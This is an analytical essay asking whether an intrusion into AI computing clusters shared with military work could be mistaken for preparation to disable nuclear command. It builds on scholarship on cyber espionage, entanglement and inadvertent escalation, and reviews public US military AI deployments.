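# Could a cyber intrusion into AI computing centres be mistaken for preparation to disable nuclear command?

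## The worry and the terms it needs

Nuclear-armed states rely on computer networks to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to their forces. Strategists have long warned that a state that found a rival's spyware in those networks might mistake it for the first move of an attack. A newer worry concerns the computing centres that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), because some of their operators also work for armed forces. A state that found an intruder in such a centre might conclude that a rival was preparing to disable its nuclear command, when the rival only wanted to copy an AI model.

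In an invented case, two nuclear-armed states are in the fifth day of a standoff at sea. Engineers at a technology company in one of them find unfamiliar software in a cluster of AI processors, and government analysts think it probably came from the other state's intelligence service. The company uses the cluster mainly to train commercial models. Under a separate contract, it also analyses satellite images for the armed forces, partly with the same staff and log-in system. The software has been copying files since the spring. Nobody can yet tell whether it can do anything else, and the head of government wants an assessment by evening.

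Parts of this scenario are already common. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), points out that the same data centres carry military and civilian work. Outsiders often cannot tell which is which. After drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, The Intercept (2026) could not establish whether those buildings served military purposes, civilian ones or both. With hidden software on a server, unlike a drone strike, there is also considerable doubt about whether an attack has happened.

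### Nuclear command, AI clusters and intrusions

Nuclear command systems are the people, sensors, computers and communication links a state uses to detect a nuclear attack, decide on a response and order it. Specialists write NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications, or C3I when they include intelligence. US doctrine gives nuclear command five functions, which the American general Jack Shanahan describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). Staff keep the forces trained and supplied, plan how the weapons would be used, and watch for threats around the world. Leaders consult and decide, and commanders carry out the decision, which may be to launch, stop or disable a weapon.

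These systems have no clear boundary. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and Shanahan adds that far more ordinary military networks feed into them or could do so. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) estimates that leaders have traditionally had some 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response. Losing a sensor or a link therefore matters even if engineers can restore it the same day.

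An AI cluster is a large group of linked processors, usually in one data centre, that a company or government uses to train or run AI models. Training sets the numerical values, called weights, that make up a model. Running a model means applying it to new material, such as a satellite photograph. The difference matters to an army because losing the cluster that runs its image analysis takes away a tool already in use, while losing a training cluster takes away a future one.

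An intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer system, whatever its purpose. In cyber espionage the intruder copies data and leaves the system working. In a cyberattack the intruder damages, disables or falsifies a system or its data. In 2024, for example, Ukrainian hackers destroyed data in a data centre with ties to the Russian military, according to Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026). Falsification can be harder to notice than destruction. The Stuxnet virus, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant while the monitoring equipment showed operators reassuring readings.

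Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to a system now so that the intruder can attack it later. The nuclear policy scholar James Acton explains in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) that states may plant malicious software in peacetime and leave it inactive for a future crisis. US agencies warn that state-backed groups are doing this in American critical infrastructure, according to *Data Center Security* (2026), a briefing for data-centre developers by the law firm WilmerHale. To the defender, pre-positioning can look much like espionage, because in both cases the hidden software has not yet done any damage. The defender must also work out who carried out the intrusion, which is called attribution, and confidence about that tends to grow only with time.

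### Inadvertent escalation and entanglement

Inadvertent escalation is escalation caused by an action that the actor did not intend to be escalatory. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) quotes an older definition that limits the term to nuclear use that grows out of a conventional war. Acton applies it more broadly, to military operations and threats in general, and includes steps well short of nuclear use. His usage fits the invented case better because no war has begun there.

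Entanglement means that nuclear and non-nuclear systems are linked, so that an action against one can affect, or seem to threaten, the other. For example, a warning satellite may serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A policy brief from the Carnegie Endowment (2018) reports that the United States, China and Russia all have some dual-role assets of this kind. An air gap, which physically separates a network from all others, should cut these links, but Acton cautions that perfect isolation is hard for states to achieve and that an air gap does not guarantee security.

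### The argument in six premises

The worry is easier to examine as a chain of separate claims about the state that finds the intruder.

1. The state discovers the intrusion and attributes it, at least tentatively, to its rival.
2. It believes that the cluster has links to nuclear command, whether through a network, a task, a vendor or staff.
3. It cannot soon tell theft from preparation to attack.
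4. It infers that nuclear command is the real target.
5. It fears a disabling strike soon, that is, an attack meant to stop it from using its nuclear forces, by destroying them or cutting them off from command.
6. It takes a step that raises the danger, such as issuing a nuclear threat or dispersing its mobile missiles.

The intrusion worsens the crisis only if every step in the chain occurs. The crisis gets no worse if the company finds nothing, or if analysts show by the afternoon that the software can only copy files and engineers also close the hole it came through. Acton notes that working out what malware can do may take longer than leaders have. Even if they know that it only copies files, an attacker could still use the same hole until someone finds and repairs it.

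Premise 5 describes the fear behind what strategists call crisis instability, the pressure on a state to act first because it fears losing its nuclear forces if it waits. Acton judges that such fears are already acute in China and Russia. The United States is more confident that its forces would survive. For such a state, he describes a variant, misinterpreted warning, in which officials read interference with command or warning systems as the prelude to a nuclear attack even though they do not expect to lose their own weapons. Either fear could lead to the steps in premise 6.

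The probability of the whole chain is the product of the six probabilities, each taken on the assumption that the earlier links hold, so the argument is most sensitive to its least likely premises. If, to use invented figures, premises 1, 3, 5 and 6 each have an 80 per cent chance of holding and premises 2 and 4 each have a 10 per cent chance, the whole chain has a chance of about 0.4 per cent. If premises 2 and 4 each have a 50 per cent chance instead, the result is about 10 per cent. A crisis might raise several of the six probabilities at once, because officials who already fear an attack tend to interpret ambiguous signs in the worst way.

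Premises 2 and 4 are also the least tested, because the older argument hardly needed them. Acton considers spyware that is already inside nuclear command networks, so the defender has little reason to think the intruder's target is elsewhere. An AI cluster, by contrast, may have no connection to nuclear command at all, and it holds other things that a rival would want.

The defending state, which holds the belief in premise 2, could be mistaken, although this should be less likely because it ought to know its own networks better than any outsider does. Shanahan finds no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he thinks its indirect use in neighbouring systems is "all but certain". He warns that nuclear decision-makers may not realise when AI in those systems has shaped the information in front of them. Officials who have never mapped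 the connections between those systems and nuclear command could struggle to rule one out within a few hours.

AI Frontiers reports that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none for using AI in nuclear decisions. This is evidence against a direct link, but weaker evidence against indirect ones, since a request for software that sorts satellite images would not mention nuclear decisions even if the results later reached nuclear planners.

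Premise 4 also requires officials to pass over the obvious explanation, that a rival is stealing valuable technology, and settle on a rarer and more frightening one. Knowing of a link to nuclear command would make that inference easier, but it would not by itself show that the intruder knew or cared about the link.

### Where the question comes from

The worry comes partly from writing on cyber threats to nuclear command. That writing began partly with the film *WarGames*, which Schneider says prompted President Reagan to start the first study of cyber vulnerabilities in the US Department of Defense. Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) examined how non-nuclear strikes on shared command and warning systems could set off a nuclear crisis. His 2020 essay applied the argument to cyber operations, which could cause a false alarm in several ways, including through spying that resembles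 an attack.

Schneider finds that scholars who start from theories of nuclear stability mostly expect cyber operations to make nuclear use more likely, while those who have studied past incidents, war games and survey experiments see little sign that cyber operations make crises more violent. Schneider says only that the second group's logic "might be extended" to nuclear weapons. That caution is fair, because a leader who tolerates the hacking of a power company may still react strongly to a threat to the nuclear deterrent. The six premises rest on the first group's reasoning, so the second group's findings are a challenge to them.

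The other source is the writing since 2025 on sabotage of AI projects, which took shape around *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to make its possible responses clear in advance so that nobody misreads a cyberattack and escalates needlessly. Critics such as Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt the scheme as a whole. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open problems how states could keep retaliation narrow and communicate its limits. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about misreadings within the AI contest itself, and their chapter on deterrence does not consider a computing cluster that the defender associates with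 nuclear command.

No published study appears to focus on this exact question. On the AI side, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) comes closest, arguing that how escalatory an attack on an adversary's AI infrastructure would be will depend on how integral the AI is to the adversary's military capabilities. This is sensible, but it concerns attacks, and an intrusion that may not be an attack is a harder case. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) calls it plausible that adversaries will target the clusters that train and serve military AI, including by cyber means. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) does connect AI with threats to command and control, but it treats AI as the attacker's tool, not as the system being broken into.

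Among writers on nuclear risk, Schneider comes closest to describing this worry. Modern warning networks send data from many sensors to a few processing centres, where AI helps analyse it for both nuclear and conventional purposes. Schneider thinks attacks on those centres are more likely to cause inadvertent escalation than attacks on individual sensors. However, she is writing about military intelligence hubs, while the cluster in the invented case belongs to a company that mostly trains commercial models.

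## Why spying on nuclear command networks can look like an attack

The argument about nuclear command networks grew out of an older one about conventional war, which the political scientist Barry Posen set out in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). The Atlantic Council (2021) counts the book among the most important works on nuclear entanglement. In Posen's scenario, two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war, and one of them, trying only to win that war, damages or endangers the other's nuclear forces. The other mistakes this for a deliberate attempt to disarm it and prepares to use its nuclear weapons, or uses them.

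James Acton's 2018 paper, *Escalation through Entanglement*, dealt with command assets in space or far from the fighting, and his 2020 essay covered cyber operations. Posen was concerned with conventional war that visibly harms nuclear forces or openly threatens them, but Acton's essay argues that an operation can trigger escalation even if it damages nothing and the intruder considers it fairly harmless.

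The intruder may have a defensive purpose. Two nuclear-armed rivals each want to know, especially in a crisis, whether the other is preparing to launch. No practical number of satellites in low orbit could watch one spot continuously, but malware inside a command network might report all the time. An intelligence service that expects to escape detection has good reason to try to plant it.

The same information would help a state that wanted to strike first. If malware revealed where a rival kept its mobile missiles, an attacker could try to destroy them before launch. Strategists call this damage limitation, which means reducing the harm a state would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying what it can of the other side's arsenal and intercepting the rest. The United States openly plans for it, and specialists believe Russia does too.

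### Why the defender may assume the worst

Ben Buchanan's book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) applies the idea of a security dilemma to hacking. In international relations, a security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, and the second state cannot tell defence from preparation for attack. States break into one another's networks partly to protect themselves, for example by learning what a rival is planning, and a rival that discovers the intrusion has reason to feel threatened.

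In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), Buchanan and the political scientist Fiona Cunningham explain why spying on a network can look like preparing to attack it. Most powerful cyberattacks require long preparation inside the target's network, where the attacker maps the system and secures access, and a spy does much the same. An intruder's purpose can also change without any visible sign. The intruders who caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015, for example, may have started out collecting intelligence. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, likewise describes cyber surveillance and cyberattack as working on essentially the same principles. It adds that pressing a key may be enough to turn one into the other.

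Analysts can look for clues to the intruder's purpose as they examine the malware, although Acton warns that the crisis may move faster than their work. An intrusion that began during the crisis, one that the intruder made little effort to hide, or a burst of traffic between the malware and its controller might suggest a plan for immediate use. Buchanan and Cunningham regard these as hints at best, since routine spying can produce the same traffic and an attack can come without it. The choice of target may be a slightly better clue. A power station's control system holds little that a spy would want, so an intruder there is more likely to be preparing an attack.

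The intruder cannot easily convince the defender that it is only spying. Admitting to the operation would help the defender remove the malware. The defender also could put little reliance on a promise never to use the access for an attack, because the intruder could change its mind the next day.

Leaders who find malware in their nuclear command network may be alarmed even if they quickly and correctly conclude that it was only for spying. That conclusion does not fix the weakness that let the malware in. They also know for certain that some of their defences failed, whereas a state that hides its missiles from satellites usually cannot tell whether the camouflage worked unless someone attacks the missiles. They may worry that the stolen data will guide a strike, and Acton thinks they might fear that the strike is close.

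A state can also fear a cyberattack when there is no malware in its systems. A well-made attack might stay hidden until leaders tried to launch their weapons and found that they could not, so a state can rationally suspect one without seeing any sign of it. If part of its command system then breaks down in a crisis because of age or bad design, officials may blame the rival. The system's operators may be tempted to agree, especially if they would otherwise take the blame. A false alarm about missiles ends when no missiles arrive, but no comparable event ends a suspicion of hidden sabotage.

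In 2010 a technical fault cut off staff at an American air base from fifty nuclear missiles. Tong Zhao and Li Bin, two Chinese scholars writing in *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), report that senior experts at China's National Defense University discussed the incident as an example of what hackers might one day cause on purpose. With that possibility in mind, officials could mistake spying on a nuclear command network for preparation to disable it.

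An intrusion is more likely to look like an attack if it is discovered during a crisis. Buchanan and Cunningham expect attackers to enter a network months or years beforehand, because preparation takes too long to start once a crisis has begun. But defenders search hardest during a crisis, so malware that has sat unnoticed for years may turn up when leaders are least able to wait for an explanation.

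### Three routes to a false alarm

Acton distinguishes three ways a cyber operation could lead a state to wrongly believe that its rival is attacking its nuclear forces. The most direct is espionage that the defender mistakes for an attack.

Malware may also spread further than its creators intended. A state might attack the computers behind a rival's conventional forces and deliberately avoid nuclear command. A flaw in the malware or an incomplete picture of the rival's networks could let it spread into nuclear systems, where the defender would probably assume that someone had put it there on purpose. Planners can often estimate the chance that a bomb will hit a neighbouring building, but the chance that malware will infect a neighbouring network is much harder to estimate, because they would need to know how the target connects to everything else and usually cannot test the malware beforehand.

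Such a crossing could happen in many places. Acton writes that every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has missiles or aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and each is a potential point of contact between nuclear and conventional command systems. Schneider agrees in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that complex and entangled networks raise the potential for inadvertent escalation. She contrasts them with highly centralised networks, where a few vital hubs can give states a reason to escalate deliberately.

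Finally, leaders could blame the wrong state for an intrusion. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into American nuclear networks, so US officials who found malware there during a crisis with one of them could not immediately be sure whose it was. Leaders might have to decide how to respond before investigators had finished, and would be inclined to suspect the state they were already confronting, much as US officials wrongly suspected Iraq of an intrusion in 1998. Acton leaves open how dangerous this would be. Doubt about the culprit might make leaders careful, or they might see the intrusion as the prelude to an all-out attack and feel unable to wait for proof.

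### What each government would fear

Acton expects these false alarms to affect governments differently. In China and Russia, malware in the command networks would feed existing fears of a disarming first strike and so create crisis instability. In the extreme case, either state might use nuclear weapons, probably in a limited way to frighten the United States into backing down.

He doubts that a cyberattack could permanently disable a nuclear arsenal. Nuclear-armed states probably have several overlapping command systems, and given enough time they could find non-electronic ways to send orders. At best, he writes, the attacker would have a "pause button". Even a pause could matter, because it would give the attacker longer to destroy missiles and leave a less coordinated retaliation for the attacker's defences to intercept. The risk of escalation depends more on what officials in Beijing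 or Moscow believe about such an attack than on how well it would work.

Chinese experts have some grounds for concern. They have read reports that the Obama administration stepped up its work in 2014 on ways to stop North Korean missiles before launch. In 2016 a US general told Congress that cyber operations were part of the country's missile defence strategy. According to Zhao and Li, Chinese experts fear that the United States could use the same methods against China. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, noted that China might also come under pressure because it appeared to be considering plans to launch its missiles while an attack was still on its way. A state with such plans depends heavily on its warning sensors, so interference with them would make it fear that it must use its forces or lose them.

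In the United States, where officials are less afraid of losing their nuclear forces, misinterpreted warning is the more likely result. In *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, Acton (2018) describes a hypothetical conventional war in Europe in which US defences are shooting down Russia's conventional missiles, so Russia attacks the early-warning system that helps guide those defences. Officials in Washington mistake this attack for preparation for a limited nuclear strike on American territory. Acton argues in his 2020 essay that they might draw the same conclusion if they wrongly believed that the warning system was under cyberattack.

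The 2018 paper identifies a further danger for the United States, which Acton calls the damage-limitation window. The United States relies on satellites and other sensors to find an enemy's mobile missiles and guide its own interceptors. If an enemy began to disable these sensors, or seemed about to, US leaders might fear that they could no longer limit the damage by the time the war turned nuclear. That fear could push them to act early.

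Acton later wrote a preface to the paper because he thought readers might take him to mean that the United States could disarm China or Russia. He believes it could not, but leaders might still want to keep the option, partly because they may not understand how badly it would probably work. The damage-limitation window also differs from crisis instability and misinterpreted warning because US officials could judge the enemy's purpose correctly and still feel the pressure, simply because they expected to lose the sensors.

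### Russian and Chinese doubts

Russian experts disagree about whether hackers could get into nuclear command. In their chapter of *Entanglement*, Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov judge that the systems commanding Russia's and other states' strategic forces are isolated, highly protected and "in all probability, not vulnerable to cyber attacks". Dvorkin is a retired major general, and Acton says that one of the three served in the branch that operates Russia's land-based nuclear missiles. But Sergey Rogov, another influential Russian scholar, said in a 2016 speech quoted by Acton that cyber weapons were probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats, because they might paralyse the whole command system.

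The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov think the radio links to satellites, especially warning satellites, are more vulnerable than the core of the command system. They accept that someone who cut those links or used them to create a false missile warning could set off an unintended nuclear war. They expect the great powers to avoid such a dangerous operation and worry more about terrorists or rogue states. That reasoning applies better to sabotage than to espionage, which an intelligence service might consider safe enough to try.

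The three authors also concede that secrecy prevents them from saying anything specific about how cyber weapons might affect nuclear escalation. Their confidence rests on isolation that outsiders cannot easily check, and it is hard to tell which view Russian commanders share. Acton cites news reports that Russia has created cyber defence units for its nuclear forces, and infers that its military may be uneasy. The units are only modest evidence of unease, since a military that felt fairly secure might also create them as a precaution.

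Zhao and Li find that Chinese analysts are acutely aware that hackers might get into China's nuclear command system. They think it very likely that China protects the system with air gaps, but they point to Stuxnet as proof that malware can reach isolated machines. Their own account of what could follow is close to Acton's. An attacker may believe that merely entering a complex and secret network gives it no power to do harm. But the defender, unable to assess the intrusion quickly, may fear that someone is about to alter critical data or code. The defender may also expect missiles or bombs to follow, because some American scholars have written that cyberattacks would probably precede or accompany a US nuclear first strike.

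Zhao and Li add that, even without a crisis, a state worried about hackers blocking a launch order may simplify its procedures for authenticating such orders, which would make a launch by mistake more likely.

Most of the Chinese experts Zhao and Li interviewed nevertheless doubted that cyber threats to nuclear command raise the risk of escalation by themselves. They thought much depends on how the threatened state responds. It could plan to use its weapons early, or it could build a backup command system that does not rely on computer networks. A backup would remove much of the pressure to use weapons early, though Zhao and Li note that cost and effectiveness are obstacles and that an enemy might find other ways to interfere with it. They consider the risks real but somewhat smaller than many foreign experts believe, partly because China's highly centralised command makes a hasty launch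 unlikely.

Some Chinese experts go further and object that the whole argument is a logical deduction with no evidence behind it. They note that states have usually been very cautious about answering cyberattacks with force. The objection is partly right, but past caution is also a limited guide. Fischerkeller points out in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* that nobody has experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers.

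Buchanan and Cunningham tried to work around this gap by studying what American and Chinese officials and strategists have written and how the two countries organise their cyber forces. They compared the argument for inadvertent escalation with other possible outcomes. Leaders who find an intruder might decide that even a successful cyberattack would do little harm. They might take the threat seriously but hold back because they do not want a war or have little hope of winning one. Or they might use the discovery to justify a step they already had political reasons to take, in which case the malware would contribute to that step but would not be its main cause.

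Buchanan and Cunningham found that American officials had recognised the risk that others would mistake spying for attack preparation. The Chinese military texts they studied noted the technical similarity but did not discuss that risk. One of these texts, a 2013 book, described how easily surveillance becomes attack, yet judged it fairly unlikely that cyber reconnaissance would start a crisis or a war. This could be a considered judgement, but Buchanan and Cunningham think it more likely that Chinese strategists had not examined the problem closely. If so, Chinese leaders might be slower to question their first impression of an American intrusion and to see how one of their own would look to American officials. The texts are now several years old, and Chinese thinking may have changed.

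### Which parts need a nuclear target

Much of this argument would also apply to a bank's computers. Malware there could switch from theft to sabotage just as quickly, analysts would need time to understand it and find how it got in, and the bank might blame the wrong country. The same is largely true of an AI cluster, but this shows only that the defender would be uncertain about an attack on that cluster. The fear for nuclear weapons comes from other parts of the argument, which need a new defence for AI clusters.

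An intruder's aim may look different in an AI cluster because, unlike a nuclear command network, the cluster holds models that a rival would want for their own sake. Buchanan and Cunningham's point about power stations is that an intruder is probably preparing an attack when there is little worth stealing. By the same reasoning, an intruder in a cluster full of valuable files is more likely to be there to steal them.

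Spies in a nuclear command network might learn where the missiles are, which is why Acton thinks that even correctly identified espionage could cause alarm. Stealing the weights of a commercial model would not help anyone find a missile. Spying on an AI cluster could cause alarm for the same reason only if the cluster held military information useful for a first strike, or if the defender believed that it did.

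Discovering that defences have failed is also more alarming in a nuclear command network than in an AI cluster. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, explains that nuclear weapons deter only as part of a larger system that links warheads, delivery vehicles and warning satellites to political and military leaders. A security hole in that system puts the deterrent itself in question. If a rival breached a company's AI cluster, the defender would need some further reason to think the rival could reach the deterrent as well.

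Leaders are also more likely to suspect an invisible attack on a system that must work at a moment's notice. They may never fully trust a launch network that they cannot test under real conditions. They would have less reason to fear hidden sabotage of a training cluster, because its failure would not stop them from ordering a launch that day.

If malware spread from an AI cluster into nuclear command, the defender would have found an intruder in nuclear command, and Acton's argument would apply unchanged. Anyone raising the newer worry about AI clusters has to show that leaders could become afraid while the malware was, as far as anyone knew, still only in the cluster.

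Of the reactions Acton describes, crisis instability is probably the hardest to apply to an intrusion into an AI cluster, because the defender would have to fear losing its ability to use nuclear weapons at all. Misinterpreted warning would apply only if the cluster contributed to warning or command. The damage-limitation window might apply more easily, at least for the United States. If a cluster analysed the intelligence that US forces would use to track mobile missiles, officials could fear losing the ability to track them without believing that their own weapons were in danger. Acton did not write about AI clusters, and how far these reactions apply depends on what a particular cluster does.

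Buchanan and Cunningham's argument covers a wider range of targets. They suggest that some leaders might see a serious threat in any intrusion into an important network, including a civilian one that supports military operations. A company's cluster with a military contract could fit that description. But those leaders might fear only a disadvantage in a conventional war. They would fear for nuclear command as well only if they knew the cluster was connected to it or could not rule that out.

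## AI clusters that share networks or tasks with military command

Leaders who learn of an intruder in an AI cluster need to know what, if anything, connects the cluster to nuclear command. Nuclear command systems might run on the cluster's computers, or on separate computers whose network exchanges data with the cluster's. Even if there is no electronic connection, officers in a warning centre might depend on analysis that the cluster produces.

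### From shared machines to mistaken beliefs

The possible links run roughly from strongest to weakest.

1. Shared machines: the same processors run commercial and military work, at once or in turn.
2. Connected networks: the military work has its own machines, but data or log-ins can pass between their network and the cluster's.
3. A nuclear task: the cluster does work on which nuclear warning or command relies, such as sorting missile-warning data.
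4. A conventional task: the cluster does work on which only conventional command relies, such as finding targets for an air campaign.
5. Belief alone: no link exists, but a rival or the owner's own leaders think that one does.

This order reflects how easily an intruder could get from the cluster into military systems, but it is a poor guide to how much the cluster's failure would harm nuclear command. The failure of a cluster that also handles an army's payroll would not affect missile warning, even though the cluster shares machines with the military. A separate machine that filters radar data might be much harder to reach, but its failure could leave officials even less time to verify a strike. For any cluster, analysts have to ask both whether an intruder could cross from it into nuclear systems and whether those systems depend on its output.

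Premise 2 of the argument holds even if the owner's leaders are wrong to think the cluster serves nuclear command. If only the rival thinks it does, the rival has a reason to break in. The owner's leaders might then interpret the intrusion as an attack on nuclear command because they know what the rival believes.

Armed forces use computers for almost everything, so "nuclear task" needs a limit. One workable test is whether nuclear warning or command would get noticeably worse, within the hours a crisis allows, if the cluster stopped or gave wrong answers. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) sorts possible uses of AI in US nuclear command by the harm they could do. It rates scheduling antenna repairs as low risk, sorting information for people in command centres as medium risk, and automated threat assessment that drives a launch decision as high risk. Under this test, threat assessment would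 clearly count as a nuclear task, but scheduling repairs would not.

Hays also classes routine monitoring of warning sensors and communication links as low-risk. That is reasonable if the concern is accidental software errors, but an intruder who falsified the readings could do more harm. False readings might hide a real fault, as they did with Stuxnet, or make a working sensor appear to have failed during a crisis.

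In the hypothetical standoff at sea, the link is a shared machine if the company analyses the armed forces' satellite images on the AI cluster itself. If it uses other computers, the shared log-in system still connects the networks, because a stolen password might open both. The cluster's task is conventional if the armed forces use the images to follow ships, and nuclear if they use them to check whether a rival is fuelling its missiles.

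### Training clusters and clusters that run models

A training cluster may take months to produce a model's weights, and few people outside the company depend on it from day to day. But a warning centre that used a cluster running finished models would notice at once if that cluster failed.

A training cluster is therefore unlikely to have a nuclear or conventional military task of its own. It is connected to military command through the models it produces. If an intruder altered a model's weights during training and the armed forces later copied that model onto an isolated network, they would copy the alteration with it. Copies made before the intrusion would be unaffected, so investigators would want to know when the intruder got in and when the armed forces took their copy.

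Companies can also move processors between training and running models as demand changes. A cluster that only trained models in March may be answering customers' requests in June, so an intruder who stayed in it throughout would have been inside both kinds of cluster.

### Schneider's argument from network structure

Jacquelyn Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* offers a way to judge which computing centres matter most. She argues that earlier writers paid too little attention to the structure of the networks an attacker would enter. A network consists of nodes, such as satellites, command posts and data centres, and the links between them. A hub is a node with many links. The internet has many small nodes and many routes between them, so it keeps working even after losing a large number of nodes. A network built around a few hubs is more efficient and easier to control,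 but it can fail if it loses only one or two of them.

She combines this with entanglement to produce four predictions.

| | Few large hubs with few routes between them | Many small nodes with many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional parts entangled | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| Nuclear and conventional parts separate | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

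Nuclear use is deliberate when a state chooses it as part of its strategy. It is accidental when nobody makes that choice, for example because crews misunderstand an order or a safety mechanism fails. Inadvertent use, in the narrow sense Schneider quotes, grows out of a conventional war.

If a state runs its nuclear forces through a few hubs that serve only those forces, an attacker can be fairly sure which network it is hitting and that the damage will last, which might tempt it to strike first. If the hubs also serve conventional forces, an enemy has good reason to attack them just to win a conventional war. It may not realise, or not care enough, that it is also blinding the other side's nuclear warning system. The owner then comes under pressure to escalate. If the network has many small nodes, each one is a less tempting target, but the complexity makes surprises and accidents more likely.

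Schneider's main example of entangled hubs is the processing centres of modern warning networks. For most of the nuclear age, missile warning relied on a few satellites that rarely served conventional forces as well. She adds that the move to cloud computing creates "large database centers that consolidate entire inventories of nuclear knowledge". An attack that blinded such a centre could open the way for a nuclear first strike. A state that feared this might put more of its forces on alert or let lower-ranking commanders launch without further orders, which would increase the risk of an accident.

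She considers three ways to attack one of these centres. An attacker could target its power, cooling or hard drives, but backups should soon restore it. Breaking into the cables and radio links that serve it would be very difficult and would often require physical access. She worries most about an attacker altering the data. Staff who do not understand how an algorithm reaches its results could respond to a small falsification by distrusting all of the system's output.

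Schneider presents these ideas as hypotheses drawn from network theory and does not test the four predictions against past crises. Her ranking of dangers also shifts slightly. When discussing intelligence networks, she singles out the processing hubs as likely sources of inadvertent escalation, but she concludes that the danger is greatest when cyberattacks hit the aircraft, submarines and missiles themselves. The case for worrying about hubs is plausible, but the table is not established fact.

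### Whether an AI cluster is a hub

Even a few racks of processors would be a hub in Schneider's sense if they merged data from warning satellites and radars and no other site could take over their work. A cluster's size does not make it a hub. A site with a hundred thousand processors may train a commercial model without taking in any live military data or producing results that warning officers need.

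Clusters that run models for the armed forces are harder to classify, partly because the work may have a backup elsewhere. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Oracle operates ten cloud regions (groups of data centres in one area) dedicated to the US government and its customers. If a military program can move to another region when its own fails, the network looks more like one with many small nodes, and the armed forces can tolerate the loss of a site. But all the regions may run the same model. Schneider warns that a component shared across a nuclear network can become a weakness throughout it. Similarly, if a model with a hidden flaw were copied to all ten regions, each would have that flaw.

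Her argument would not fully apply even to a cluster that was clearly a hub, because she mostly considers what happens after someone disables a hub or corrupts its data. In the invented case, nobody has yet found any damage. Her table can help identify clusters whose loss would frighten leaders, but it is not evidence that leaders would mistake spying in one of them for the start of an attack.

Her point about altered data comes closest to closing this gap. If warning officers learn that an intruder has been inside their analysis system for months, they may stop trusting its output even if every figure is correct. They would then lose part of their warning picture, without any attack on it, until engineers had checked the system.

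### What the United States has made public

Most of the public evidence about American military AI concerns conventional command. On 1 May 2026 the Department of Defense announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle became the eighth. The systems are for the department's Impact Level 6 networks, which cover information classified up to secret, and its Impact Level 7 networks, which are for more sensitive material.

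The department says the systems will help staff combine data, understand complex situations and make decisions. It doesn't mention any nuclear task, but these purposes are broad enough to include one, and a state would be unlikely to reveal it in a press release.

Oracle's dedicated regions, some of which handle top secret material, suggest that companies set machines aside for secret government work. The agreements do not imply that this work shares machines with commercial model training. Shared machines are therefore more likely in unclassified military work. This is compatible with UNIDIR's observation that the same data centres carry military and civilian work, because one building can hold both sets of machines, and the same company may look after them.

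Military use of these models is widespread. More than 1.3 million defence staff used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI platform, in its first five months, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). At the end of August, the platform added Grok and ChatGPT alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). But the number of users is weak evidence of how much losing the models would disrupt the armed forces.

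A dispute with the AI company Anthropic gives a better idea of how quickly the armed forces could replace a company's models. Anthropic would not allow unrestricted use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and in March 2026 the US defence department declared it a supply-chain risk. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department had almost finished moving its classified work to other models. Although fast-tracked, the move was due to finish about seven months after the declaration. Switching one urgent task in an emergency should be quicker than moving everything. Even so, the timetable suggests that the armed forces can replace a company's models in peacetime but might struggle to do so during a five-day standoff.

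*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and find targets in the 2026 war against Iran, which greatly shortened the time they needed for targeting. Two larger programmes, a joint command network for all the services and the Air Force's battle management system, use AI to connect sensors with weapons. Hays classes the first as conventional and says the second has no formal part in nuclear operations. But he thinks the tools in both could be useful for nuclear command, so the separation may not last.

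AI has made less visible progress in nuclear warning. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine data from satellites, radars and other sources to identify threats. Agahi describes both projects, and Hays says the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms for telling missile paths apart in cluttered conditions.

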